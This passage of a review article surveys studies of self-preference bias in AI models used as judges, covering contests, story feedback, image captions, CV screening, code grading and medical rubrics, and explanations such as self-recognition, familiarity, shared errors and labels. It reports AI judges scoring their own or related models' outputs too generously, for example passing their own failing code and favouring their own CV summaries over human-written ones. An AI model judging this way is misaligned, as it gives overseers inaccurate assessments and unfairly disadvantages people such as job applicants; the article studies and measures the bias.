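| Llama 3.1-8B | Llama 3-70B | +5.2 | +2.6 to +7.8 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Llama 3.3-70B | +5.3 | +3.0 to +8.0 |

Nine of the 12 combinations are clearly positive, and the average is +4.2 points. But only the first two rows measure self-preference, and their results have opposite signs. The other rows measure family preference.

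Length could explain much of the pattern for GPT-4o-mini. It leaned towards longer answers by 11.3 points more than people did, the largest gap of any judge, so subtracting the other judges' weaker preference for length would leave most of its own in place. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers in the six languages other than English, and in all six they were the longest of the five models'. In English, GPT-4-0613 wrote the answers for this comparison, and they were the shortest of the five on average. GPT-4o-mini disfavoured them, while GPT-5, which leaned more towards shorter answers in English than people did, favoured them by 11 points.

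The Claude results are harder to explain by answer length. Claude models wrote the shortest answers overall, and Claude Sonnet 4 preferred longer answers more than people did, but it still favoured its relatives by six to eight points. This is probably the study's best evidence of family preference. Length could also help explain Claude Sonnet 4.5's −22.9 in the equal pairs. If that model also writes briefly and prefers longer answers, it would vote against its own answers even if it had no specific bias against them.

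The intervals account for the choice of requests but not for every source of uncertainty. Only one person labelled each comparison (a second step reviewed the labels), so the study can't measure how often people disagree. Three of the six unrelated judges are Qwen models, so the baseline depends heavily on Qwen models' preferences. Two of the six often failed to return a usable verdict.

### Small effects in story feedback

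*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, 2026) tested models that advise writers, and checked whether the judges favoured feedback from their own model families. The judges, Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, compared feedback on short stories, some of it from smaller models in their own families. The study compared the win rate each judge gave its own family's feedback with the win rate the other two judges gave the same feedback.

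The Gemma judge rated its own family 3.8 points higher than the other two judges did, and the Llama judge rated its own 2.6 points higher, while the Qwen judge rated its own 2.8 points lower. On average, judges favoured their own family by 1.2 points. The study gives no confidence intervals, and because each judge is compared with only two others, one unusual judge can shift all three figures.

The Gemma judge gave Llama's feedback a win rate 5.1 points lower than the other two judges did. This was the largest gap in the results, and it did not involve a judge's own family. Judges with different preferences will disagree by a few points about most contestants, so a family effect of three or four points is hard to distinguish from ordinary disagreement.

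### Judges that look at images

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026), 12 models that process both images and text each captioned 4,500 photographs. Each model then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human-written captions for reference and once without.

No human graded the models' captions. The researchers instead compared each model's score for its own captions with the average score from all 12 judges, after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how widely it spread its scores. All 12 models rated their own captions above that average, with and without the reference captions. With references, the gap ranged from 0.49 standard deviations for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B. GPT-4o had the second-smallest gap, at 0.55.

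These numbers can't be converted into percentage points. With 12 judges, the highest possible score is √11, or about 3.3. Suppose 11 judges give a model's captions an adjusted score of exactly 0.70. The model will reach 3.3 whether it gives itself 0.71 or 0.95. InternVL2.5-8B's score therefore shows that it was nearly alone in rating its own captions as highly as it did, but not how far its rating was from the other judges' ratings.

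A model may also overrate its own caption because it repeats, when judging, a mistake it made when writing. Gemini 2.5 Pro described some wood in one photograph as beehives and added a beekeeper who wasn't there. It then gave that caption a perfect score, while most of the other judges scored it below their own averages.

### Screening CVs

The largest estimates come from hiring. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, August 2025) used 2,245 CVs that people had written before AI writing tools were common. The researchers removed the summary at the top of each CV and had nine models each write a replacement from the rest of the document, keeping to the typical length of the human summaries. Each model then saw the human summary and its own for the same candidate, in random order, and chose the stronger one.

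The researchers report the gap between the two selection rates, so a gap of 98 points means the judge chose its own summary 99% of the time and the human one 1%. Eight of the nine models favoured their own summaries, with gaps from 26 to 98 points. The exception was the small Llama 3.2-1B, which chose the human summaries slightly more often, for a gap of −3 points.

Much of this could be deserved, since models write fluent summaries and many applicants don't. To adjust for quality, Xu and colleagues fitted a regression:

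log odds of choosing a summary = β₁ × (judge wrote it) + measured features of the text

The measured features included length, tone, the share of long words and the overlap with the rest of the CV. When the measured features were equal, GPT-4o favoured its own summary by odds of about ten to one (β₁ ≈ 2.3), or about 91% to 9%, a gap of 82 points. The gap was 79 points for Llama 3.3-70B, 78 for Qwen2.5-72B and 72 for DeepSeek-V3, but only 28 for Mistral-7B and 12 for Llama 3.2-3B.

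These controls measure style better than quality. A summary is better if it picks out a candidate's most impressive achievement, but counts of long words and pronouns may not show this. The researchers therefore recruited 18 people to compare summaries. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3-70B still preferred their own summaries even when people had preferred the human-written ones, which is stronger evidence of bias. However, each person judged only 30 pairs.

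The effect also persisted in a more realistic test in which models polished the human summary instead of writing a new one. The adjusted gaps were between 47 and 69 points for all models except Mistral-7B and the two smallest Llamas.

To estimate the effect on applicants, the researchers simulated shortlisting 30 times for each of 24 occupations. Each run had five candidates, each with a human-written CV and a version with the judge's own summary. The judge picked four of the ten CVs, so an unbiased judge would pick two of each kind on average. The gap in favour of the judge's versions ranged from 23 to 60 points across occupations. It was largest in sales and accounting and smallest in agriculture and the automobile trade.

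Xu and colleagues describe the judge's versions as "23% to 60% more likely" to make the shortlist, which probably understates the effect. If the percentages are shares of the shortlist, a 60-point gap gives the judge's versions 3.2 of the four places and the human versions 0.8, which makes the judge's versions four times as likely to get in. Real shortlists would probably show a smaller effect, because few applicants compete against someone with identical qualifications.

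The judges mainly preferred AI-written summaries to human ones. Most of the effect disappeared when they compared their own summaries with another model's. After the same adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries by 12 points over GPT-4o's and by 15.5 over Llama's. GPT-4o favoured its own by 4.9 points over Llama's but preferred DeepSeek's to its own by 17.9. Llama's preference was within four points of zero against both. Across the six comparisons, the judges favoured their own summaries by an average of 2.2 points.

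### Why the estimates differ

Llama 3.3-70B's measured bias varied widely between tests. It favoured its own CV summaries over human ones by 79 points but was nearly neutral between its own and those of other models. It disfavoured its own answers by 3.2 points in *PRIMEAPE* and by 15.1 in the equal pairs. On Roytburg and colleagues' factual questions, it had a surplus of 23.3 points.

That last figure covers only the questions where Llama's answer was worse. If a judge's own answer is worse in 10% of comparisons and it has a 20-point surplus in those, its overall win rate rises by two points. On easy tasks, a strong judge can therefore have a large bias in the few comparisons where its answer is worse and hardly affect the ranking. On harder tasks, its answer will be worse more often, so the same surplus will matter more.

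Self-preference also depends on the criterion. In Mikhailov and colleagues' results, it averaged 5.7 points for overall quality and 5.3 for naturalness, but 1.7 for safety. People had called 94.6% of the safety comparisons a tie, so there was less to disagree about. The wording of the prompt can matter even more. Llama's preference for its own CV summaries fell from 79 points to 30 when the prompt told it not to consider whether a human or an AI had written them.

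Results for one version of a model may not apply to the next. DeepSeek-V3-0324 had a bias of 2.4 points in the equal pairs, while the later DeepSeek-V3.2 had a bias of 22.6 points. The newest judges in these studies date from 2025, so their figures are only a rough guide to current top-ranked models.

When models compete only with other models, the averages differ much less than the individual results. The averages below were calculated from the published figures.

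| Study | Estimates | Average (points) | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, equal pairs | 20 | +1.6 | −22.9 to +30.7 |
| Mikhailov and colleagues, own and related models | 12 | +4.2 | −7.0 to +11.0 |
| Stahl and colleagues, related models | 3 | +1.2 | −2.8 to +3.8 |
| Xu and colleagues, CVs, model against model | 6 | +2.2 | −17.9 to +15.5 |

A reasonable guess is that an unfamiliar judge favours its own answers by one to five percentage points. Any particular judge could easily be off by ten points in either direction, enough to turn an even contest into a 60–40 one, and a few are off by 20 or 30. Much of that spread probably comes from judges' preferences about length and style rather than from authorship, but the effect on a contestant's votes is the same. The bias against entries written by people could be far larger.

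## Why do models favour text that resembles their own?

Most of these studies hid the authors' names from the judges, so any favour towards a judge's own answers had to come from the text itself. Researchers have suggested four explanations: the judge recognises its own writing, finds it familiar, makes the same mistakes when judging as when writing, or has the same taste in both roles. A fifth applies to contests in which the prompt tells the judge who wrote each answer. More than one explanation can be true at once.

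### Self-recognition

A judge might recognise its own writing and rate it higher for that reason. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested this on summaries of 2,000 news articles. They showed GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of summaries, one by the model itself and one by another model or a person. In separate prompts, they asked which summary was better and which one the model had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

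The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 (trained the finished models a little further) to pick out their own summaries. After 500 examples, both models were right more than 90% of the time, and their preference for their own summaries had grown. Across all the fine-tuned versions, recognition and preference rose together in roughly a straight line.

This doesn't prove that recognition causes preference, as Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge. They ruled out one alternative, that the training had improved the models' summaries and so made the preference deserved. They also trained versions on unrelated questions, such as which summary was longer or had more vowels, and found the same relationship between recognition and preference. That fits the theory, but it would also fit if training just made the models more decisive about both whose summary it was and which was better,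 and the researchers did find that training made the models' choices more confident. The models may also have learned a habit. Both prompts showed two summaries and asked for a "1" or a "2", so a model trained to give the number of its own summary might keep doing so when the question changed to quality.

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B to claim Qwen 3.0 30B's answers as its own, then had it rank several models' answers to 805 requests. Qwen's answers moved up by an average of 1.14 places. When they trained Qwen to claim the answers of the larger GPT-OSS 120B, those answers moved up by 0.33 places. So training a judge to claim another model's text as its own can also make it rank that text higher.

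Training models to claim their own text had less consistent results. After this training, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers higher by as much as 0.76 places and Qwen by 0.45, but Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower after five of seven kinds of training. The gains were largest when the training prompts most resembled the judging task, as we would expect if the models carried a habit from training into judging.

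Models without this training may claim a text as their own because they prefer it, rather than prefer it because they recognise it. St. Amand and colleagues tested 21 models and found that they tended to claim whichever text they rated as better. They were nearly always right when the other text came from a much weaker model, and did worse than chance when it came from a much stronger one. Against a model of equal strength, most could pick out their own text somewhat better than chance, so they have some ability to recognise it.

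The 2024 study also had no human verdicts on which summaries were better, so its correlation might partly reflect a preference for better summaries. Quality can't explain all of the self-preference, though, because when two models each compared their own summaries with the other's, their average votes for themselves added up to more than 100%. Pombal and colleagues also found a link between recognition and self-preference in newer models, but it too is only a correlation.

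### Familiarity

The second explanation doesn't require the judge to know who wrote anything. A language model generates text one word (or piece of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to each possible next word. *Perplexity* measures how surprising a finished text is to the model:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Here *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities that the model assigned to each of the *n* words. Suppose a judge reads "Boil six minutes" and assigns the three words probabilities of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is 4, as if the judge had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. If a rival wrote "Simmer six minutes" and the judge gave "Simmer" a probability of 1/32, with the other two probabilities unchanged, the product would be 1/512 and the perplexity 8. The judge would find the second version more surprising even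 though the advice is nearly the same.

Models mostly write words to which they assign high probability, so their own text tends to have low perplexity for them, meaning that they find it predictable. If judges also overrate low-perplexity text, they will overrate their own. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. They grouped the pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity and compared the judges' choices with people's in each group. Four of the six judges favoured the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did.

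The researchers then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that didn't. For four of the six judges, an answer with a given perplexity advantage won about equally often in both groups. This suggests these judges were overrating predictable text, whoever wrote it.

The study's most quoted result, however, is about GPT-4, which these tests left out. GPT-4 chose its own answer in 94.5% of the cases where people preferred it, but chose the rival's answer in only 42.5% of the cases where people preferred that one. The difference, 0.520, was the largest of the eight judges measured. Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so they couldn't check whether familiarity explained this difference. The six judges they did test were small open models from around 2023, such as Vicuna and Koala. They added some Llama models, which also overrated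 predictable text but hadn't written any of the answers.

Later work supports part of the theory. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compare answers to 194 requests. Each judge saw answers by a relative, meaning another model from its family, but none of its own. Judges supported a relative's answers more than judges from other families did, by 3.4 points for Llama, 8.4 for Gemma and 6.7 on average. Relatives' answers were also much more predictable to the judges, with a typical perplexity of about 2, compared with 4 for other families' answers.

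Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges' preference for answers from their own model family was connected to how predictable they found those answers. In a regression that adjusted for quality, length and style, being from the judge's family raised an answer's odds of winning by about 35%. Adding predictability to the regression reduced that to about 12%, and the underlying coefficient shrank by 61%. The researchers warn against reading the 61% as the share of the bias that familiarity causes. Shared training data, for example, could make an answer both more predictable to the judge and more likely to win.

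Familiarity also leaves much of the bias unexplained. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which tested judges on answers in different languages, the correlation between preference and perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4. For the same difference in perplexity, the judge was more likely to pick an English answer if the other answer was in Chinese. It also isn't obvious why a judge should mistake predictable text for good text. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that surprising text may come from subjects the judge has less knowledge of, but that wouldn't explain a strong bias in GPT-4, which had more knowledge than the other judges.

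### Shared errors

A judge without an answer key may have to solve the problem itself and compare answers. If it makes the same mistake as the contestant, it will mark the wrong answer as correct. The judge's own answers match its reasoning most closely, but any model prone to similar mistakes would also benefit.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of such similarity called CAPA. Two accurate models will agree on many questions just because both are right, so CAPA subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

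CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each get 70% of a set of four-option questions right. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on 49% of the questions and would choose the same wrong option on 3% (0.3 × 0.3 × 1/3), for an expected agreement of 52%. If they actually agree on 76%, CAPA is 0.24 / 0.48 = 0.5. A score of 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy, and 1 is the maximum. (The full version uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option, instead of just their final choices.)

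Each of 39 models answered 8,707 hard questions from 14 subjects twice, once as multiple choice, which a program could mark, and once in its own words. Nine judge models then marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. Judges tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks.

Much of that correlation can be explained without bias, because more accurate models are also more similar to capable judges. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 across the nine judges, but remained significant for all of them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers by the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version, with 51% correct to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

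Both percentages were far too high, so the judge was missing many errors by both models. Shared errors are a special case of poor judging, in which the judge's mistakes help contestants that resemble it. Goel and colleagues also found that models' errors are becoming more alike as the models improve. If that trend has continued, choosing a judge from another company will offer less protection than it used to.

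The study didn't check whether judges favoured a contestant mainly on the questions that both got wrong, so some of their preference for similar models could come from style. Shared errors also explain little about how judges treat requests with no single right answer, such as writing a story.

### Inherited taste

Judges can also differ from people in taste. In one of Wataoka and colleagues' examples, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 began by saying it couldn't see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5 just gave the list. Neither answer contained a mistake, but people preferred GPT-3.5's and GPT-4 preferred its own. GPT-4's training had presumably taught it to include and favour such caveats.

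This preference can extend to other models, because developers often train new models on text written by older ones. A student model trained on GPT-4's answers may pick up its habit of adding caveats along with the facts, and GPT-4 may then favour the student. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Preference Leakage*, using GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3-70B as teachers. Each teacher answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers. The teachers then judged contests between the students.

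For each student, the researchers calculated how far its own teacher's verdict exceeded the average of the two teachers' verdicts:

excess = (win rate from own teacher − average win rate from both teachers) / average win rate from both teachers

The *preference leakage score*, the average of the two students' excesses, was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini. In an otherwise even contest, that means each teacher gave its own student a win rate of about 62%, and the other teacher gave that student about 38%. The score was 16.4% for Llama and Gemini but −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. A second set of students, based on Qwen-2.5-14B, showed the same pattern.

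Because one student wins whenever the other loses, we can't tell from the score which of the two teachers is biased. All the high scores came from pairs that included Gemini. Gemini's preferences may have been unusual, or GPT-4o and Llama may have had similar preferences.

The researchers then varied the relationship between the judge and the teacher, using only the GPT-4o and Gemini pair:

| Relationship between judge and teacher | Preference leakage score |
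|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher was itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same company, older series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5) | 2.8% |

In the second row, the judge's influence passed through two rounds of training with little loss. Students also seem to win more favour by copying a judge's writing than by learning its preferences. The score was 23.6% when a student copied the teacher's answers, but 5.2% when it learned only from the teacher's verdicts on pairs of answers.

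Self-recognition doesn't explain these results. When asked to identify their own students' answers, the three teachers were right only 30% to 53% of the time, no better than guessing. A small classifier trained to tell which of the three students had written an answer was right 82.4% of the time. So the answers did carry traces of the teachers' writing, but the teachers favoured those traces without being able to identify their source.

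The study doesn't explain why a teacher model favours its own style. One possible reason is that the style is familiar. Another is that the same training shaped both how the model writes and what it rewards, in which case its preferences would differ from people's but would not be a preference for itself as such.

### Labels

The last explanation is that a judge may change its score because the prompt says an answer is its own, regardless of the text. Panickssery and colleagues tested this in 2024 by swapping the author labels on pairs of summaries. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to whichever summary carried their own name, but on only one of the two collections of articles. Llama 2 showed no clear effect.

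Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, designed a task in which judges couldn't recognise a model by its phrasing, because all the text was pre-written. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose 20 ingredients for a story from a fixed list of 200 sentences, and repeated this 30 times. The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

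Without labels, seven of the ten judges scored their own selections higher on average. Kimi K2.6 had a gap of 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluding two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. Including those two judges raised it to 0.181, but the average effect across all ten was not significant in a statistical model that let the bias vary by judge. The estimated bias differed widely between judges in that model, so some may have favoured themselves while others did the opposite.

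In the second experiment, the researchers paired a judge's own selection with one by another model that the judge had scored almost equally. The judge then scored each selection twice more, once with a label calling it "your own selection" and once with a label crediting "another language model". The "your own selection" label raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the other label. Who had actually made the selection made no detectable difference.

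All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own than to those labelled as another model's, but the labels did not shift every judge's scores in the same way. Compared with its scores without labels, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored selections 0.30 points higher under the "own" label and 0.34 lower under the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its scores under the "own" label, by 0.28, and GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores under the "other" label, by 0.34. Five other judges followed Gemini's pattern, DeepSeek-V4-Pro followed Claude's, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under both labels.

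The effect was less uniform when the judges scored research proposals from 1 to 10. An "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) also found that judges rated text more generously when told it was theirs, but in that study the effect tended to be largest when they had actually written the text.

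Chae and colleagues argue that their first experiment counts against familiarity as the explanation. Each model made fairly consistent selections, so its own selections should have been the most familiar to it, yet on average the judges didn't favour their own. But they didn't measure perplexity, and they shuffled the 20 sentences before each judgment. A list of someone else's sentences in random order may not be much more predictable to the model that chose them.

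### What each explanation predicts

The five explanations make different predictions about what should happen to a judge's favour towards its own text when an organiser changes the contest.

| Explanation | Names removed | Text paraphrased | Judge replaced by a related model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-recognition | Remains if the judge can still recognise the text | Falls if the new wording hides the author | Mostly disappears |
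| Familiarity | Remains | Falls if the new wording is less predictable | Remains, but weaker |
| Shared errors | Remains | Remains, since the errors are still there | Remains where the models share errors |
| Inherited taste | Remains | Falls if the style changes | Remains, but weaker for distant relatives |
| Labels | Disappears | Remains as long as the label does | Depends on the label |

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of whether hiding model names reduces self-preference. Eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions from practising American doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers. The paper measures bias as the number of places higher a judge ranked its own answer than the other seven judges did. With names hidden, all eight judges favoured themselves, by 1.22 places on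 average. The bias was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for Qwen3.8-27B. For 200 of the questions, the judges also ranked the answers with names shown, and the average bias was slightly lower, at 1.15 places compared with 1.24 when names were hidden.

Labels therefore can't be the main source of self-preference in blind contests. It is harder to say why showing names reduced the bias here when Chae and colleagues' labels increased it. One difference is that Chae and colleagues told the judge that a selection was its own, whereas here the judge saw eight product names and would have had to know which was its own. Its rivals' reputations may also have affected the ranking, since it saw their names too.

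Li and colleagues ran the most informative test of paraphrasing, which organisers can also use to hide authorship. They had another model rewrite the students' answers to remove the teacher's style, formatting or wording while keeping the meaning. The leakage score for the GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the style, 9.8% without the formatting and 11.2% without the wording. For the Llama and Gemini students, it fell from 18.8% to 14.6%, 14.5% and 18.2% respectively. Shared errors can't explain these drops, because the content stayed the same. Taste and familiarity both could, since rewriting also changes how predictable the text is. The remaining leakage might come from the content, or from style that the rewriting failed to remove.

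Replacing the judge with a relative weakens the bias but doesn't remove it, as both Awuni and colleagues' family effect and the leakage scores show. The medical study allows a more direct comparison. Ansari and colleagues report that judges from the same family, including the author itself, ranked an answer 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. They say that this figure can't separate a preference for the family from a preference for oneself. But it can be combined with the 1.22, which compares the author with all seven other judges. Let *A* be how many places higher the author ranks its answer than outside families do, and *R* the same figure for the author's relative:

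(*A* + *R*) / 2 = 1.27 and *A* − *R*/7 = 1.22

The solution is *A* ≈ 1.39 for the boost judges gave their own answers and *R* ≈ 1.16 for the boost they gave relatives' answers, so relatives' answers got more than four-fifths as large a boost. For self-recognition to explain this, judges would have to mistake their relatives' answers for their own most of the time. Familiarity, shared errors and shared taste could each produce the same result without self-recognition.

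## Does a written checklist remove the bias?

A judge that favors an answer's style can call it the better answer without giving a reason. A rubric makes this harder. If a contestant recommends boiling the egg for ten minutes, the judge can't easily mark "gives a time between five and seven minutes" as met. *Autorubric* (2026), which presents software for grading with rubrics, argues that scoring each criterion separately also reduces halo effects, where a good impression on one point raises the marks on others.

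A judge with a written checklist still has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion, and it could be more lenient with its own answers.

### Criteria that a program can check

Pombal and colleagues tested this with 12 models from five families: Gemma 3, Llama 4, Qwen 3, Claude 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT models. Each model answered the prompts, then graded all 12 models' answers against yes-or-no criteria. A program could check the verdicts in two of the three benchmarks, IFEval and LiveCodeBench. IFEval has 541 prompts with precise instructions, such as using no commas. LiveCodeBench has programming problems. The researchers turned each of 5,685 tests into a criterion, and the judge had to predict whether the code would pass.

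Their measure looks only at criteria that an answer failed according to the program, and counts how often the judge wrongly marks them as met:

overestimation ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

A ratio of 1 means that the judge is equally lenient with itself and with unrelated models (those from other families). On LiveCodeBench, eight of the 12 judges had a ratio clearly above 1. The table shows seven of the 12 judges.

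| Judge | Accuracy over all verdicts | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.03 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 |

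On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but most were too close to 1 to be significant. Some couldn't have been much higher. Gemma 3 4B wrongly passed 95.8% of unrelated models' failures, so its ratio could have been at most 1.04, even if it had passed all of its own. GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, but it had failed only 32 criteria and wrongly passed seven of them, which is too few to conclude much.

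### How the most accurate judge can have the highest ratio

GPT-5 was both the most accurate judge of code and the one with the highest ratio. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a judge grades ten contestants, including itself, on 1,000 tests each. Its own code fails 50 tests, and the judge wrongly passes ten of those, or 20%. The other nine contestants fail 200 tests each, and the judge wrongly passes 18 of those 1,800 failures, or 1%. The ratio is therefore 20. But if the judge makes no other mistakes, it has made only 28 errors in 10,000 verdicts and is 99.7% accurate. Its own score rises from 95% to 96%, while its rivals' scores rise by an average of 0.2 percentage points.

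A worse judge might fail 200 tests itself and pass 60% of its own failures and 50% of everyone else's. Its ratio would be only 1.2, but it would give itself 12 extra points and its rivals 10. That two-point advantage is larger than the first judge's advantage of 0.8 points.

The real results show the same reversal. GPT-5's code failed about 6% of the tests. If GPT-5 had passed its own failing code as rarely as it passed unrelated models' failing code, its score would have been about two points lower. The same calculation gives about seven points for Llama 4 Maverick, whose code failed over a third of the tests, even though its ratio was only 1.34. (Both figures ignore correct code that the judges wrongly failed.) Someone choosing a judge by the ratio alone would reject GPT-5 and might accept Maverick. Studies should report absolute error rates alongside the ratio, because the ratio measures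 how unequally a judge treats contestants but not how much that affects the scores.

The ratio can also rise when a judge improves. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on IFEval rose from 84% to 92%, and its ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.63. The judge may have become more biased, or it may just have made fewer errors when judging other models, which shrinks the ratio's denominator.

### Are GPT-5's mistakes just harder to spot?

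A strong programmer's failures are often subtle, so a judge might pass them more often regardless of who wrote them. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the answers by how accurately all 12 judges had marked them. In the three groups that held most of GPT-5's failures, its ratio was between 7 and 15. They also compared GPT-5 with one model at a time, using only the tests that both had failed. The ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1 against GPT-oss-120B and 12.3 against Qwen3-235B. The difficulty of judging GPT-5's failures therefore seems to explain a good part of the ratio of 20, but not all of it.

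Even on the same test, one wrong program can be more convincing than another. GPT-5 may also repeat as a judge the error it made as a programmer. GPT-oss-120B passed GPT-5's failures nine times as often as it passed those of unrelated models, a higher ratio than for its own failures. This could be because the two models make the same errors or because GPT-5's errors are hard to spot.

The published range for GPT-5's ratio, 16.6 to 24.6, is probably too narrow because it was calculated as if every test were independent. Each problem has about 32 tests, and one bad program can fail dozens of them, so GPT-5's 337 failed tests may come from only a small number of programs.

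### Is a checklist better than a comparison?

On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues also had the nine open models judge in three other formats: marking all the criteria at once, estimating the fraction met, and comparing two answers. Self-preference was significantly worse in pairwise comparisons than in the other formats. It was slightly worse when models marked one criterion at a time than when they marked them all together, perhaps because a narrow question makes it easier to explain away a failure. Estimating the fraction met was about as good as giving separate verdicts.

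The judge used the same criteria in every format, whether it saw them one at a time or all together. The experiment therefore compares ways of giving a verdict and can't show what effect the checklist itself has. The benefit probably comes from not showing the judge its own answer next to a rival's.

In a medical study by Ansari and colleagues, judges ranked eight answers to doctors' questions using a main prompt that listed five criteria. Judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places too high with this prompt and 1.26 places too high when the criteria were removed, which is no real difference. But the criteria were broad and were for an overall ranking, so judges could apply them loosely.

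A stricter rubric may do better. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), judges graded answers against a rubric with an official answer. Judges based on 5.6 Luna gave their own model's answers 0.874 on average and Sonnet 5's answers 0.886. Sonnet 5 judges gave Luna's answers 0.861 and their own model's 0.864. Neither model meaningfully favored its own answers. The evidence is limited because it covers only one model from each family, but it makes sense that an answer key would help, since it leaves less room for shared errors.

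### Medical advice

Most rubrics contain criteria that no program can check. Pombal and colleagues studied such criteria using HealthBench, the test of medical chatbots. They calculated how far each judge's score for a contestant differed from a reference score, then subtracted the judge's average difference across all contestants to adjust for leniency.

Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by 10.9 points out of 100 and GPT-5 by 4.6, the two largest figures. Seven of the 12 judges overrated themselves and five underrated themselves. The average, calculated from the published figures, was +1.4 points, similar to the averages from contests without checklists.

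Gemma 3 4B's figure is partly the ordinary error of a weak judge. Several other small judges also overrated its answers, by three to five points, and it underrated GPT-5, the best contestant, by 12.5. But it also seemed to favour its own family. It gave two larger models in that family 8.5 and 5.8 extra points, but gave Llama 4 Scout, the weakest contestant, only 1.6. GPT-5's figure of 4.6 points would matter more in practice, because the best models are often only a few points apart.

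Llama 4 Scout also shows why the ratio isn't enough. When an answer failed a criterion, it wrongly passed its own answers less often than other models' answers, for a ratio of 0.80, but it still gave itself 2.6 points too many. Its answers failed more criteria than most, so even a lower error rate produced more undeserved passes.

The reference scores came from a panel of five models (Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-235B, GPT-oss-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.5), which voted on every criterion. These models may share tastes, and the panel also includes a member of every judge's family, which can hide bias. When the researchers left each judge's family out of the reference, GPT-oss-120B's ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26 and GPT-5's from 1.54 to 1.67, while the other judges' ratios barely changed.

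*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) is a smaller test that includes human verdicts. Experts in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting wrote criteria and marked reports by OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528. The three models also judged the reports. Compared with how they marked the other two, Grok 4 overrated itself by 0.2 points, DeepSeek by 0.9 and o3 (at medium reasoning effort) by 1.9, calculated from the published figures. Some judges from other companies also overrated o3 the most, so even its 1.9-point gap may not be favouritism.

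### Which criteria are most vulnerable?

Pombal and colleagues fitted a regression to 211,872 HealthBench verdicts to find which kinds of criteria a judge is especially likely to get wrong in its own favour. Each effect below is the factor by which a kind of criterion multiplies the odds of such an error when the judge wrote the answer, on top of any effect it has on the odds for other models' answers.

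| Kind of criterion | Multiplies the odds by | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Communication theme | 6.5 | 1.1 to 38 |
| Emergency referrals | 2.2 | 1.2 to 3.9 |
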